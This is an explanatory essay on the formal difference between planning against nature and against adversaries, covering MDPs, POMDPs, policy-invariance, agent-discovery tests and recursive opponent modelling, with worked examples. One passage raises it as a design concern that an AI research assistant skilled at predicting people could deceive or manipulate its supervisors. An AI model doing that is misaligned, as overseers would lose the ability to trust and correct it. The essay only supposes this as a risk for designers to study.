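# Planning against nature and planning against adversaries: the formal distinction, and which of the two research needs

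## Decisions against nature and games against other players

Planning against nature means choosing what to do when the outcome depends on the planner's own act and on circumstances that have no interest in the result. A farmer plans around the weather when deciding when to sow, and a chemist plans around the laws of chemistry when deciding which compound to make next. Planning against an adversary means choosing what to do when the outcome also depends on someone who has their own aims and acts with the planner in mind, as chess players and generals must. Decision theory is the study of the first kind of problem, and game theory is the study of the second.

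Decision theory and game theory share most of their vocabulary but differ in where the planner's expectations come from. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, decision theorists treat the likelihood of each outcome as fixed outside the decision, by "moves of nature". Game theorists have the planner infer that likelihood from the other players' reasoning, which in turn takes account of the planner's.

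### Acts, states and payoffs

In the simplest decision problem, a planner picks one act from several. A state is one way the world might be in the respects that affect the outcome, and the planner usually does not know which state holds. The act and the state together determine the outcome, and the payoff is a number that measures how much the planner values it. Statisticians and engineers often use losses or costs instead and minimize them. When the planner makes a series of choices, it needs a policy, which is a rule for what to do after every possible history of acts and observations. Game theorists usually call this a strategy, and it may include random choices.

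If the planner can put a probability on each state, every act has an expected utility, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by the probabilities of the states that produce them. The usual advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. A planner without probabilities can instead use minimax, which means choosing the act whose worst possible result is the least bad.

These rules can select different acts in the same problem. *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has three acts and faces three possible states of nature. If the robot knows only which states are possible, minimax selects the first act, which never costs more than 1. If the robot has observed nature over many trials and can assign the states probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, the second act is best, with an expected cost of −1 (a gain). With probabilities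 of 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10, the first act is best again. Good statistics about nature are therefore useful, but a planner who always prepares for the worst case ignores them.

When other agents are involved, a best response is the act or policy that does best against a given policy of the others. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a small example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player (Row) picks a row, the other (Column) picks a column, and the number where they meet is the amount Column loses to Row.

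| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| R2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| R3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Row gets at least 1 from R1, 5 from R2 and 3 from R3, so Row picks R2 under minimax. Column loses at most 7 in C1, 5 in C2 and 10 in C3, so Column picks C2. The resulting payoff is 5, and the two choices form an equilibrium because neither player can do better by moving alone. Row would be foolish to hope for the 10 in R3, since Column has every reason to avoid C3. Assuming the worst would often be too cautious against the weather, but here it is a reasonable prediction of what the other player will do.

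### A biased coin and an opponent

A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a planner who knows this scores a point for each correct guess. The best strategy is to always guess heads, which wins 60% of rounds. A planner who guesses heads with probability p wins with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. Guessing heads on 60% of rounds, to match the coin, wins only 52%, and guessing heads half the time wins 50%. The planner can make the same guess for a thousand rounds, and even announce it, without changing how the coin falls.

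Now suppose that, instead of a toss, an opponent chooses which side of the coin faces up, hides it under a hand, and scores whenever the guess is wrong. Over the first hundred rounds, the opponent happens to choose heads 60 times. The record looks just like the tossed coin's, so a planner who reads it the same way will keep guessing heads. An opponent who notices this will choose tails every time, and the planner's share of wins will fall from 60% to 0%. Switching to tails helps the planner only until the opponent notices the change.

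The planner can protect itself by guessing at random. Suppose it guesses heads with probability p, and the opponent learns p but cannot predict any single guess. The opponent's best response is to lay whichever side the planner guesses less often, so the planner wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A planner who guesses heads 60% of the time then wins 40% of the rounds. The planner's guaranteed chance of winning is highest at p = 1/2, where it wins half the rounds whatever the opponent does.

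Game theorists call this game matching pennies. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the winner of a round gains 1 and the loser loses 1. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one player would always rather switch. The game does have an equilibrium in which both players randomise evenly, so each wins half the time and averages zero.

The same record of a hundred rounds can support two different policies, depending on whether a coin or an opponent produced it. Random guessing wins ten percentage points less often than the best policy against the coin, but it is the only policy that secures 50% against an alert opponent. The planner therefore has to know which of the two produced the record before using the frequencies.

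### Robinson Crusoe and the exchange economy

The contrast took its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Economists of the time, especially those of the Austrian School, often began with Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that Crusoe, who must get the most satisfaction he can from the goods he has, faces an ordinary maximization problem, though the calculation may be hard. He controls every variable that matters except things like the weather, which follow fixed statistical laws, so he can account for them by taking expected values.

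When a person trades with others, the result also depends on what the others do, and each of them is trying to maximise something different. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems", and said that nobody had dealt with it in classical mathematics. They argued that adding a second person changes the kind of problem, whereas giving Crusoe a thousand more goods to allocate only makes his calculation longer.

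They argued that the trader can't handle other people with probabilities the way Crusoe handles the weather. The data Crusoe faces are "dead", meaning that none of them reflects another person's will, whereas prices and offers do. The other people follow rational principles of their own, and their actions depend on what they expect the trader to do, just as his depend on what he expects of them. A statistical assumption about their behaviour leaves out how they respond to him. The opponent with the coin is a small example of this difficulty. The 60% was an accurate count of past rounds, but it became useless as a forecast once the opponent had seen how the planner used it.

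Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognized that some encounters with other people are not like this. They wrote that when interests are roughly parallel, the problem comes closer to a simple maximum problem, and that when there are very many participants, each one's influence may become negligible, so a more conventional theory might work. One wheat farmer among a million may be able to treat the market price much as he treats the rain. The difference depends on whether anyone else's choice responds to his, which the presence of other people doesn't guarantee.

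### Games against nature

Statisticians soon applied the new theory to problems like Crusoe's by describing them as though they had a second player. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered an experimenter who must use observations to make a decision, such as what value to report for an unknown quantity. The experimenter wants a low risk, defined as the average loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of the observations. Risk depends on the experimenter's decision rule and on the true probability distribution behind the data. The experimenter chooses only the rule, and Wald proposed treating Nature as the player who chooses the distribution.

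The theory of zero-sum games then applies in full, with Nature as player 1 and the experimenter as player 2. A randomised strategy for Nature corresponds to a prior, the probabilities assigned to the possible distributions before any data come in. The experimenter's minimax strategy is the rule with the smallest maximum risk.

Wald saw that the analogy fails because the experimenter wishes to minimise the risk, but "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" it. Since Nature's choice is unknown, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did, but he did not insist on the point. A reader who rejected that attitude could still use the mathematics, because it leads to results about which rules are admissible. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and this test assumes nothing about Nature's aims.

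*Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum, compares the various criteria for playing such games axiomatically, by asking which general principles each one satisfies. Nature has no payoffs from which a planner could predict its next move, so a planner who also lacks probabilities must decide how cautious to be on some other ground, which leaves room for several rival criteria.

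LaValle allows the probability of each state of nature to depend on the planner's act, as when a robot that drives faster is more likely to skid. The robot must then gather separate statistics for each act, over many trials. But LaValle rules out nature adapting its strategy from one trial to the next.

### Wiener's two devils

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the best-known illustration of this distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He wrote that the scientist plays a game against disorganisation, and that it matters a good deal what kind of devil this opponent is. He took two possibilities from theology. The Manichaeans held that good and evil are opposing powers, while Augustine held that evil is only the absence of good.

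Wiener's Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win and will use any trick to do it. He keeps his policy secret, changes it if we show signs of working it out, and bluffs. Wiener took from von Neumann the point that bluffing can win the occasional hand on weak cards, but also stops opponents from acting on the certainty that a player never bluffs. Random guessing protects the planner in the coin game in a similar way.

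Wiener compared nature to the Augustinian devil, which he called "the measure of our own weakness". Finding out how either works may take everything we have, but neither will change its behavior to confuse us once we have found out. Wiener cited Einstein's remark that the Lord is subtle but not "simply mean".

Wiener inferred from this that a physicist's results depend on his best moments and a chess player's on his worst. The physicist can take as long as he needs, and nature does not change to counter his methods, so he can fail with nineteen designs and still make a discovery with the twentieth. A chess player can make nineteen strong moves and still lose through one blunder, because an alert opponent will take advantage of it. Wiener offered himself as evidence, perhaps not quite seriously, saying that he had done effective work in science but that carelessness at critical moments kept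 spoiling his chess.

The inference is sound for the physicist he describes, but it rests on two conditions that he treats as one. Nature must not respond to the physicist's methods, and a failed attempt must do little harm and leave the physicist free to try again. When an engineer's bridge collapses in a gale, her worst moment has decided the result even though she faced no adversary. Best moments decide the result when failure does little harm and another attempt is easy, which is true of much laboratory work but not of many other decisions against nature.

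Wiener also thought that scientists come to expect fair dealing because they spend their working lives facing nature, an "honorable enemy." He wrote that this habit is necessary for effective science but tends to make scientists the dupes of unprincipled people in war and politics. He held that guarding against a malicious nature wastes effort, except with hysterical patients, who often perform for an audience, and germs, which mutate after a cure seems to have eliminated them.

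### Does research need only the first kind of planning?

If Wiener's physicist is typical, choosing experiments and deciding what to investigate next are decisions against nature, and a researcher could make them well with no skill at anticipating opponents. Wiener's own exceptions give some reason to doubt that the physicist is typical, and so does ordinary research, in which scientists study people who know they are being studied and compete with rivals for the same discoveries.

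Whether research needs planning against adversaries matters to people who design AI research assistants, because a system that is good at predicting what people will notice and believe and how they will respond has much of what it would need to deceive or manipulate its supervisors. Some designers would therefore like an assistant that is good at science but does not reason strategically about people. If research needs only planning against nature, they can leave out planning against adversaries without making the assistant worse at science. If research needs both, leaving it out will make the assistant worse at part of its job, and the designers have to find out which part.

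## Where the formal line is drawn

An adversary responds to the planner's choices, but so do many things that aren't adversaries, such as a thermostat that turns up the heating when someone opens a window. The models mathematicians use for decisions made over time are a useful starting point for identifying which kinds of response matter.

### Three models of planning

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a single agent choosing repeatedly in a world whose rules stay the same. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines it by four items, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of possible states, and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. R gives the reward from a single step. The present state must contain everything about the past that bears on the future.

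The planner usually counts later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. The value of a state, V(s), is the largest expected total the planner can get from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. With this equation, the planner judges an act by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

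In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the planner can't see the state, only observations that depend on it, as a doctor sees symptoms and not the disease. The model adds a set of observations and a function Z that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The planner keeps a belief, a probability for every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The belief summarizes everything useful in the history, so the planner can apply the Bellman equation to beliefs instead of states.

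A stochastic game, ⟨N, S, A, T, R⟩, extends an MDP with a set N of agents who all act at each step. With two agents, T(s′ | s, a, b) depends on the planner's action a and the other agent's action b, and each agent has its own reward function. An MDP is a stochastic game with only one agent.

### Absorbing the other agents into the environment

Suppose the planner knows the other agent's policy π, so that it knows the probability π(b | s) of each act b in each state. It can then average over what the other agent will do:

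T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

R′(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) R(s, a, b)

Both sums run over the other agent's acts, so the only act T′ and R′ depend on is the planner's own. If A now contains only the planner's acts, ⟨S, A, T′, R′⟩ is an ordinary MDP. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) gives this construction for any number of opponents, whose behaviour becomes noise in the transitions and rewards.

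If the other agent's act depends on earlier events, the planner can put those events into the state. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. As illustrative payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against this strategy, the only state the planner needs is the opponent's next move.

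With γ = 0.9, always cooperating against tit-for-tat is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A planner that defects once gets 5 but then faces a defection, and the best it can do from there is worth 27. Defecting is therefore worth 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, so cooperating is better. Against Pavlov, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then cooperates only after rounds in which both players made the same move, the best plan is to always defect. The planner's payoffs then alternate between 5 and 1, which is worth just over 31.

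The planner has found the best policy against each of these opponents without modelling either one's goals. In its calculation, tit-for-tat's retaliation is no different from the burn that follows touching a hot stove. An opponent that only reacts to observed acts by a fixed rule is formally part of nature. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues make the general point that if the other agents aren't learning, the environment is Markovian and single-agent methods are enough.

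### When the planner does not know the other policies

If the planner doesn't know its opponent's policy, Zhu and Lin treat that policy as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a POMDP. The planner starts with a probability for each policy the opponent might have. After observing each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies each policy's probability by the probability that policy gave to the action, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

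An opponent might be playing either tit-for-tat or Pavlov. A planner that always cooperates will never find out which, because both strategies cooperate in return. If it defects twice, tit-for-tat will defect in the third round and Pavlov will cooperate. This test reduces the planner's total from 30 to about 27.8 if the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, and raises it to just over 31 if the opponent is playing Pavlov. The test is worth running only if the planner thinks Pavlov is at least 68% likely. The planner can decide whether to run this experiment on its opponent with the same equation it would use for an experiment on a chemical.

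Working this out exactly is feasible only for small problems. Zhu and Lin built 13 planners, some exact and some approximate, and tested them on a route-planning task with up to 50 agents. They point out that one shortcut, planning as though the current belief will never change, can give a worse policy because it doesn't account for what the planner will learn from the opponents' later actions.

Their framework also assumes that opponents ignore history and don't learn during play, which they call a strong assumption. A planner can sometimes handle opponents who remember the past by adding past moves to the state, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Learning looks like a bigger obstacle. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, write that the environment becomes unstable if the planner treats opponents with changing policies as part of it, and that models fitted to past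 play lag behind an opponent who is still learning.

But a learner can follow a fixed rule too. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues represent an agent's way of learning as a function from its history of observations to a policy. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of estimated payoffs and adjusts an entry after each reward, using the same rule each time. A planner who knows the rule can include the table in the hidden state and treat the learner as part of a POMDP, like the rest of the environment. The instability that Yu and colleagues describe affects planners whose models leave the learning rule out. Including it may make the state far too large to compute with, but this practical difficulty does not make the learner formally different from nature.

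### Policy-invariance

An opponent falls outside these models when the planner's policy can affect it by some route other than the planner's acts. This suggests a criterion. An environment is policy-invariant if, for every history h and act a,

P(o | h, a, π) = P(o | h, a, π*)

for every next observation o and any two policies π and π* that could both have led to that history and act. Two planners who have seen and done the same things, and who now do the same thing, must face the same chances even if they would have acted differently in other circumstances. Every MDP and every POMDP meets this condition.

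The criterion separates the two versions of the earlier coin game. An opponent who keeps count of past guesses and lays the coin accordingly is policy-invariant, since the count is part of the history, but an opponent who learns the planner's probability p of guessing heads is not. In the first round, when there is no history, a planner with p = 0.6 who happens to guess heads will find tails, while a planner with p = 0.4 who also guesses heads will find heads. The history and the act are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the policy.

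An opponent might learn a policy from the planner's code or from a spy. It might also infer the policy from the planner's situation, as economists expect the public to do with governments. Kydland and Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that economic planning is "not a game against nature" but one against rational economic agents. Suppose a government keeps taxes on factories low this year. Its record and its present act are the same whether or not it intends to raise the tax once companies have built more factories, but companies that can work out its intention will invest only if it plans to keep the tax low.

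Kydland and Prescott mainly argued that a government that always makes the best decision for the current situation will not get the best result overall, even if it judges every effect correctly. In the tax example, raising the tax may well be best once the factories exist, but a government known to decide this way gets fewer factories. *Rules Rather than Discretion* concludes that control theory, which engineers use to steer machines and other physical systems, cannot apply to economic planning when people form rational expectations about policy.

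The Bellman equation relies on policy-invariance. Because the probabilities of an act's outcomes don't depend on what the planner would have done elsewhere, the planner can judge each act separately, working backwards from the end, and a plan that is best at the start remains best as it unfolds. The planner also never needs to randomise, which was its only protection in the coin game against the opponent who knew p. A planner who knows exactly how an opponent will respond to each policy can still look for the policy with the highest payoff, but it has to compare whole policies rather than build the best one act by act.

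### Four grades of environment

The criterion divides environments in two, but it is useful to make a finer distinction on each side.

| Grade | What the environment's next response depends on | Policy-invariant? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Chance and its own past | Yes | The weather |
| Reacting to acts | The history and the planner's present act | Yes | A thermostat; a chess program with fixed code |
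| Adjusted to the policy | The planner's policy as well | No | An opponent who has read the planner's code |
| Modelling the planner's model | Also what the planner believes about the opponent | No | A rational rival |

The weather is fixed in this sense because the farmer's decision to sow affects the harvest but not the rain. A thermostat responds when the planner changes the room's temperature, but its response doesn't depend on what the planner intends to do next.

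The chess program is a more surprising case of policy-invariance, because its designers built it to win and it chooses moves by searching through its opponent's possible replies. But its code determines which replies it considers, and these are the same for any player who reaches the same position by the same moves. The other side can therefore have a stake in the outcome and still be policy-invariant, in which case the planner doesn't need to take its own policy into account when predicting the other side. A chess player who knows the program's code can in principle treat the game as an MDP, although relying on an opponent to stay fixed is risky.

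The grade of a learning opponent depends on how it learns and on where the history begins. Suppose a rival team studies a player's last hundred games and prepares an opening against her. If the history includes those games, the team is reacting to her acts. If the history begins with the coming match, the team belongs in the third grade, because its preparation reflects her policy through games outside the history.

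An opponent can also belong in the third grade without reacting during play. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a version in which an adversary fixes the rewards for every round before the game starts. If the adversary knows the gambler's policy at that point, the rewards depend on that policy, even though the gambler's choices during the game can't change them.

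A rational rival belongs in the fourth grade because it predicts the planner's policy by considering what the planner expects the rival to do. Yu and colleagues distinguish opponents who reason this way from those with a fixed policy and from "naïve" learners, who adapt without modelling the planner's reasoning. The third and fourth grades differ in how the opponent works out the planner's policy and in how much the planner must consider to predict the opponent, but both fail the test of policy-invariance.

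### Is a sealed bid any different from the weather?

Suppose two companies submit sealed bids for a contract, and the rival has already sealed its bid when the planner writes its own. Nothing the planner does now can change the rival's bid. An objector could say that the criterion must therefore count the rival as part of nature, like the weather, and that the two really differ in the evidence available about each. The planner can estimate the bid from the rival's costs and from what the rival probably expects the planner to do, but it can't use incentives or expectations to predict the weather.

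*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides the basis for a reply. It represents games as causal diagrams with two layers. One layer contains the decisions, such as the two bids. The other contains the decision rules behind them, along with the probabilities and payoffs that define the game. Neither bid causes the other, so no arrow joins them. But each company chooses its rule in light of the other's, so arrows run between the rules. Causal modellers usually assume that the mechanisms in a system are independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others. The paper points out that games break this assumption.

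They then distinguish two kinds of outside intervention. A post-policy intervention changes something after the agents have settled on their rules, without their knowing. A pre-policy intervention comes earlier, and the agents know about it when they choose their rules.

Their main example is a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and who may go to university before applying for a job. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 1 by rejecting one, and loses 2 by hiring a lazy worker. The only input to its automated hiring system is whether the applicant went to university.

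If someone forces the worker to go to university after the system has settled on its rule, the worker's expected payoff is 7/2 under a rule of hiring graduates and −3/2 under a rule of rejecting them. If a lottery instead sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this in advance, a degree no longer reveals anything about temperament. The firm then does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 17/4. If the lottery were secret and the system had settled on hiring only graduates, the worker's expected payoff would be just 7/4. The difference comes from what the firm knew when it chose its rule.

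The sealed bids work in the same way. If the planner changes its bid after the rival has sealed its own, the rival's bid stays the same. If the planner changes its rule for bidding and the rival learns of this before deciding, the rival's bid may change too. Hammond and colleagues note that the difference between the two kinds of intervention depends on what agents know when they decide, not on the order in which they move. In these terms, an environment is policy-invariant when changing the planner's rule does not change how the environment responds to any given history and act, even if it could have learned of the change beforehand. The weather meets this definition, but a rival that learns the planner's rule before deciding does not, even if it seals its bid before the planner bids.

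This answers the objection only when the rival can observe or infer at least part of the planner's policy. If the planner secretly changes its rule for reasons no rival could guess, the rival's bid doesn't depend on the change, and the objector is right about that auction. The planner can then treat the bid as an uncertain quantity, and the rival's incentives as evidence about what it probably bid. This situation is rare among rivals who meet repeatedly or know each other's costs.

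### Testing for an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses similar diagrams to identify which parts of a system are agents. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and heads left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right finds it 70% of the time. If an experimenter makes the cheese 90% likely to be on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, the mouse will start heading left. A device that always goes right would keep doing so, even though it would now find the cheese only 30%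 of the time. The two behave identically before the change, so someone has to intervene to tell them apart.

By this test a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it as before. But Kenton and colleagues add that designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, they conclude that a program trained by trial and error usually doesn't adapt once it is finished and so isn't an agent, but the training process is. A chess program with fixed code isn't an agent by itself either, but it is when its programmers are included.

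This test and policy-invariance often agree, because the planner's policy affects what a rival's actions achieve, so a rival that adapts to the effects of its actions will adapt to that policy if it knows the policy. But the two tests measure different things. The mouse is an agent, but if all it knows about the experimenter is where the cheese has been, its choices depend only on the history, and the experimenter can treat it as part of nature. A simple device that reads the planner's code and applies a fixed rule to it is not policy-invariant, but it may have no aims and so not be an agent. The same may be true of Newcomb's predictor, which forecasts the planner's choice in a well-known thought experiment. Policy-invariance is the more useful test for deciding how to plan, because it directly tests whether the planner has to include its own policy in its forecast.

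Kenton and colleagues also describe games in which their method for finding agents gives the wrong result. In one, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's payoff, while the second agent's choice affects both payoffs. The first agent can therefore influence its own payoff only through the way the second responds to its decision rule, much as a person benefits from being known to keep promises. The method assumes that agents don't use their decision rules to influence each other in this way, so it classifies the first agent's choice as chance, mistaking a strategic agent for part of nature.

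Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision also depends on which variables the modeller includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also criticises them for never defining what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and their method finds an agent only in the version with them. Policy-invariance has a milder form of this problem, since moving the start of the history can change the result, as it did with the chess player's rivals. Anyone applying the criterion therefore has to say what the history includes and who could change the system during the period being planned for. A player preparing for one match against a chess program can take its code as given, but if she expects to face next year's version as well, she has to consider what its programmers will learn about how she plays.

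## Modelling an opponent who models you

A rational opponent chooses according to what it expects the planner to do, so the planner can't predict the opponent without working out what the opponent expects. In the coin game, suppose the planner has guessed heads several times running. An opponent who expects another heads will lay tails. A planner who foresees this will guess tails, an opponent who foresees that will lay heads, and so on without end. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) describe the general case in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*: a fully rational agent needs beliefs about what the other will do, beliefs about the other's beliefs about it, and so on upwards. Reasoning through these levels is called recursive modelling. No planner can work through endless levels, so it needs some way of ending the regress.

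### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The best pick depends entirely on what the others pick.

One way to end the regress is to assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. In level-k models, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the others. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks about 22. In a large group, where one player's number hardly moves the average, a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)^k.

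Equilibrium ends the regress differently, because it requires everyone's beliefs to be correct at once. If everyone picks x, the target is 2x/3, which equals x only when x = 0. If everyone picks 0 and expects the others to do the same, nobody has a reason to change. Mathematicians call 0 a fixed point because another round of reasoning gives 0 again.

A player can also approach 0 by ruling numbers out. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67. If nobody picks more than 67, the target can't exceed 44, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 30, and so on. The first step takes only arithmetic. For the second, the player must also be confident that the others can do the arithmetic, and for the third, that the others are confident of this about each other.

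Experimental subjects don't get that far. Rosemarie Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) reported an average of about 37 in the first round, with many picks near 33 and 22. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so a level-2 player would have come close to winning and an equilibrium player would have done badly. When the same people played again, their numbers fell towards the equilibrium of 0.

The level-k account has its own weakness, because it assumes each player is sure that everyone else reasons exactly one level below her. A level-2 player picks 22, but if everyone is at level 2, the target is 15. Cognitive hierarchy models relax this assumption by letting each player expect a mixture of lower levels. A player who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of about 42 and picks 28, but she still expects nobody to reason as far as she does.

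### Types and common knowledge

In the guessing game, everyone knows what everyone else wants. Suppose instead that two companies bid for a piece of land, and the higher bidder gets it and pays what it bid. Each company knows what the land is worth to itself but not to its rival. A company must now form beliefs about how much its rival values the land, how much its rival thinks the company values it, and so on.

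John Harsanyi's solution, which he published in 1967, was to call each player's private information its type, and to assume that chance selects the types from a distribution that all the players know. Suppose each company's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the rival always bids half its valuation. A bid of b, up to 50, then wins with probability 2b/100. For a company that values the land at v, the expected profit is

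(v − b) × 2b/100,

which is highest at b = v/2. Bidding half is therefore the best response to bidding half, and the two policies form an equilibrium. A company that values the land at 60 bids 30, wins 60% of the time and makes an expected profit of 18. It never finds out its rival's valuation, and it needs no separate estimate of its rival's beliefs, because the shared distribution determines them.

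The distribution has to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, consider this impractical when designing an agent that will meet others it knows nothing about. Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory*, cites a result by Halpern and Moses about agents whose messages can get lost or take an uncertain time to arrive. Such agents can't reach common knowledge in finite time unless they are willing to assume they know more than they do.

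Many games also have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one a player should expect. Gmytrasiewicz repeats economist Ken Binmore's comparison with a quadratic equation, where nobody can say which of the two roots is right without knowing what problem the equation came from. He prefers what Roger Myerson called the decision-analytic approach, in which a planner predicts what the other players will do, then solves its own problem. The usual approach in game theory is to solve all the players' problems together, like simultaneous equations.

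### Two robots and a line of trees

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (1995), turned the decision-analytic approach into a procedure. The planner starts with a table of its payoffs and lists possible models of each other agent, with a probability for each model. An intentional model describes a rational agent and contains that agent's payoff table and its models of everyone else. A sub-intentional model describes something that isn't rational, such as a piece of furniture, which will probably stay where it is. A no-information model gives every available action the same probability.

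Intentional models can contain further intentional models, but Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that the nesting must stop because a real agent has information only down to some depth. The planner puts a no-information model at that depth and works back up, using the predictions from each level to find the best action at the level above.

They give the example of two robots surveying a hazardous site. Information from lookout point P1 is worth 2, and information from P2 is worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either one gathers, but each pays for its own travel. The first robot pays 1 to reach P1 and 2 to reach P2, while the second pays 2 and 1. These are the first robot's payoffs:

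| | Second goes to P1 | Second goes to P2 | Second stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| First goes to P1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| First goes to P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| First stays put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Trees stand between the second robot and P2, and the first robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the second can see through them. The first robot also doesn't know what the second expects it to do, so it assumes the second considers each of the first robot's possible acts equally likely.

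If the second robot doesn't know about P2, it expects 0 from going to P1 and 1 from staying put, so it stays. If it can see P2, it expects 11/3 from going there, more than from either alternative, so it goes. The first robot therefore predicts that the second will stay put with probability 0.9 and go to P2 with probability 0.1. The first robot's expected payoffs are then 1.4 for P1, 2 for P2 and 0.4 for staying put, so it goes to P2. If the chance that the second robot could see P2 were above 25%, the first robot would do better going to P1.

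The first robot reasons at level 2 here, since it predicts a level-1 robot that expects random behaviour. But it also considers that the second robot may see a different world than it does, which a simple level-k model leaves out.

If both robots had common knowledge of the situation, it would be an equilibrium for either one to take P1 and the other P2. The recursive method recommends a single act, but which act depends on what the planner assumes at the lowest level of the recursion. Albrecht and Stone point out that each agent using such a method believes it reasons more deeply than the other. Two robots with the same design would both believe this, and at least one would be wrong.

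### Putting beliefs into the state

The robots choose only once. For a series of choices, the planner can again treat the other agent's unknown policy as a hidden part of the state, and add that agent's beliefs to it. Gmytrasiewicz took a step towards this with a model in which each possible state pairs a physical situation with a probability distribution over models of the other agents. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi developed the idea into the interactive POMDP in 2005.

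For each model of the other agent, the planner predicts the next physical state by averaging over that agent's possible acts, just as it does when it treats a known opponent as part of the environment. A sub-intentional model gives the probabilities of those acts directly, using a rule based on past observations. To get them from an intentional model, the planner has to solve the other agent's own planning problem, which includes that agent's beliefs about the planner.

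The planner must also keep these beliefs up to date. When a poker player raises, she learns something about her opponent's cards from the reply, but she must also consider what the raise led her opponent to believe about her own cards. In an ordinary POMDP, the planner updates only its own beliefs.

Each further level multiplies the work. Suppose the planner considers ten intentional models of one opponent, each of these contains ten models of the planner, and each of those contains ten models of the opponent. The planner then has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 planning problems to solve before its own. With four opponents and ten models of each, the three levels total 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640. Albrecht and Stone explain that the problems at the bottom are standard POMDPs that treat the other agents as noise. Even these can take a great deal of computation to solve exactly, so researchers use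 approximations and leave out branches unlikely to change the decision.

An opponent that reasons to a finite level counts as a policy-invariant environment, like a chess program with fixed code, if its starting beliefs don't depend on the planner's policy. A level-1 player in the guessing game, for example, picks 33 whatever rule the planner follows, because it assumes how the planner will behave and never learns the planner's actual policy. An equilibrium opponent is not policy-invariant, because its beliefs about the planner are correct by definition and so change when the planner's policy changes.

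Reconstructing a finite-level opponent's beliefs may still help a planner, especially one with no record of past play. But a planner that has watched the opponent in enough similar situations can predict the opponent's behaviour from that record alone.

### A formal test for strategic behaviour

Level-k models need a level-0 rule that doesn't involve reasoning about other players. Random choice clearly qualifies. Researchers have found that richer rules predict people's choices better, but it is harder to tell whether those rules qualify, because a rule that never refers to beliefs may produce the same choices as one that does. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore classify rules by the choices they produce across all possible games.

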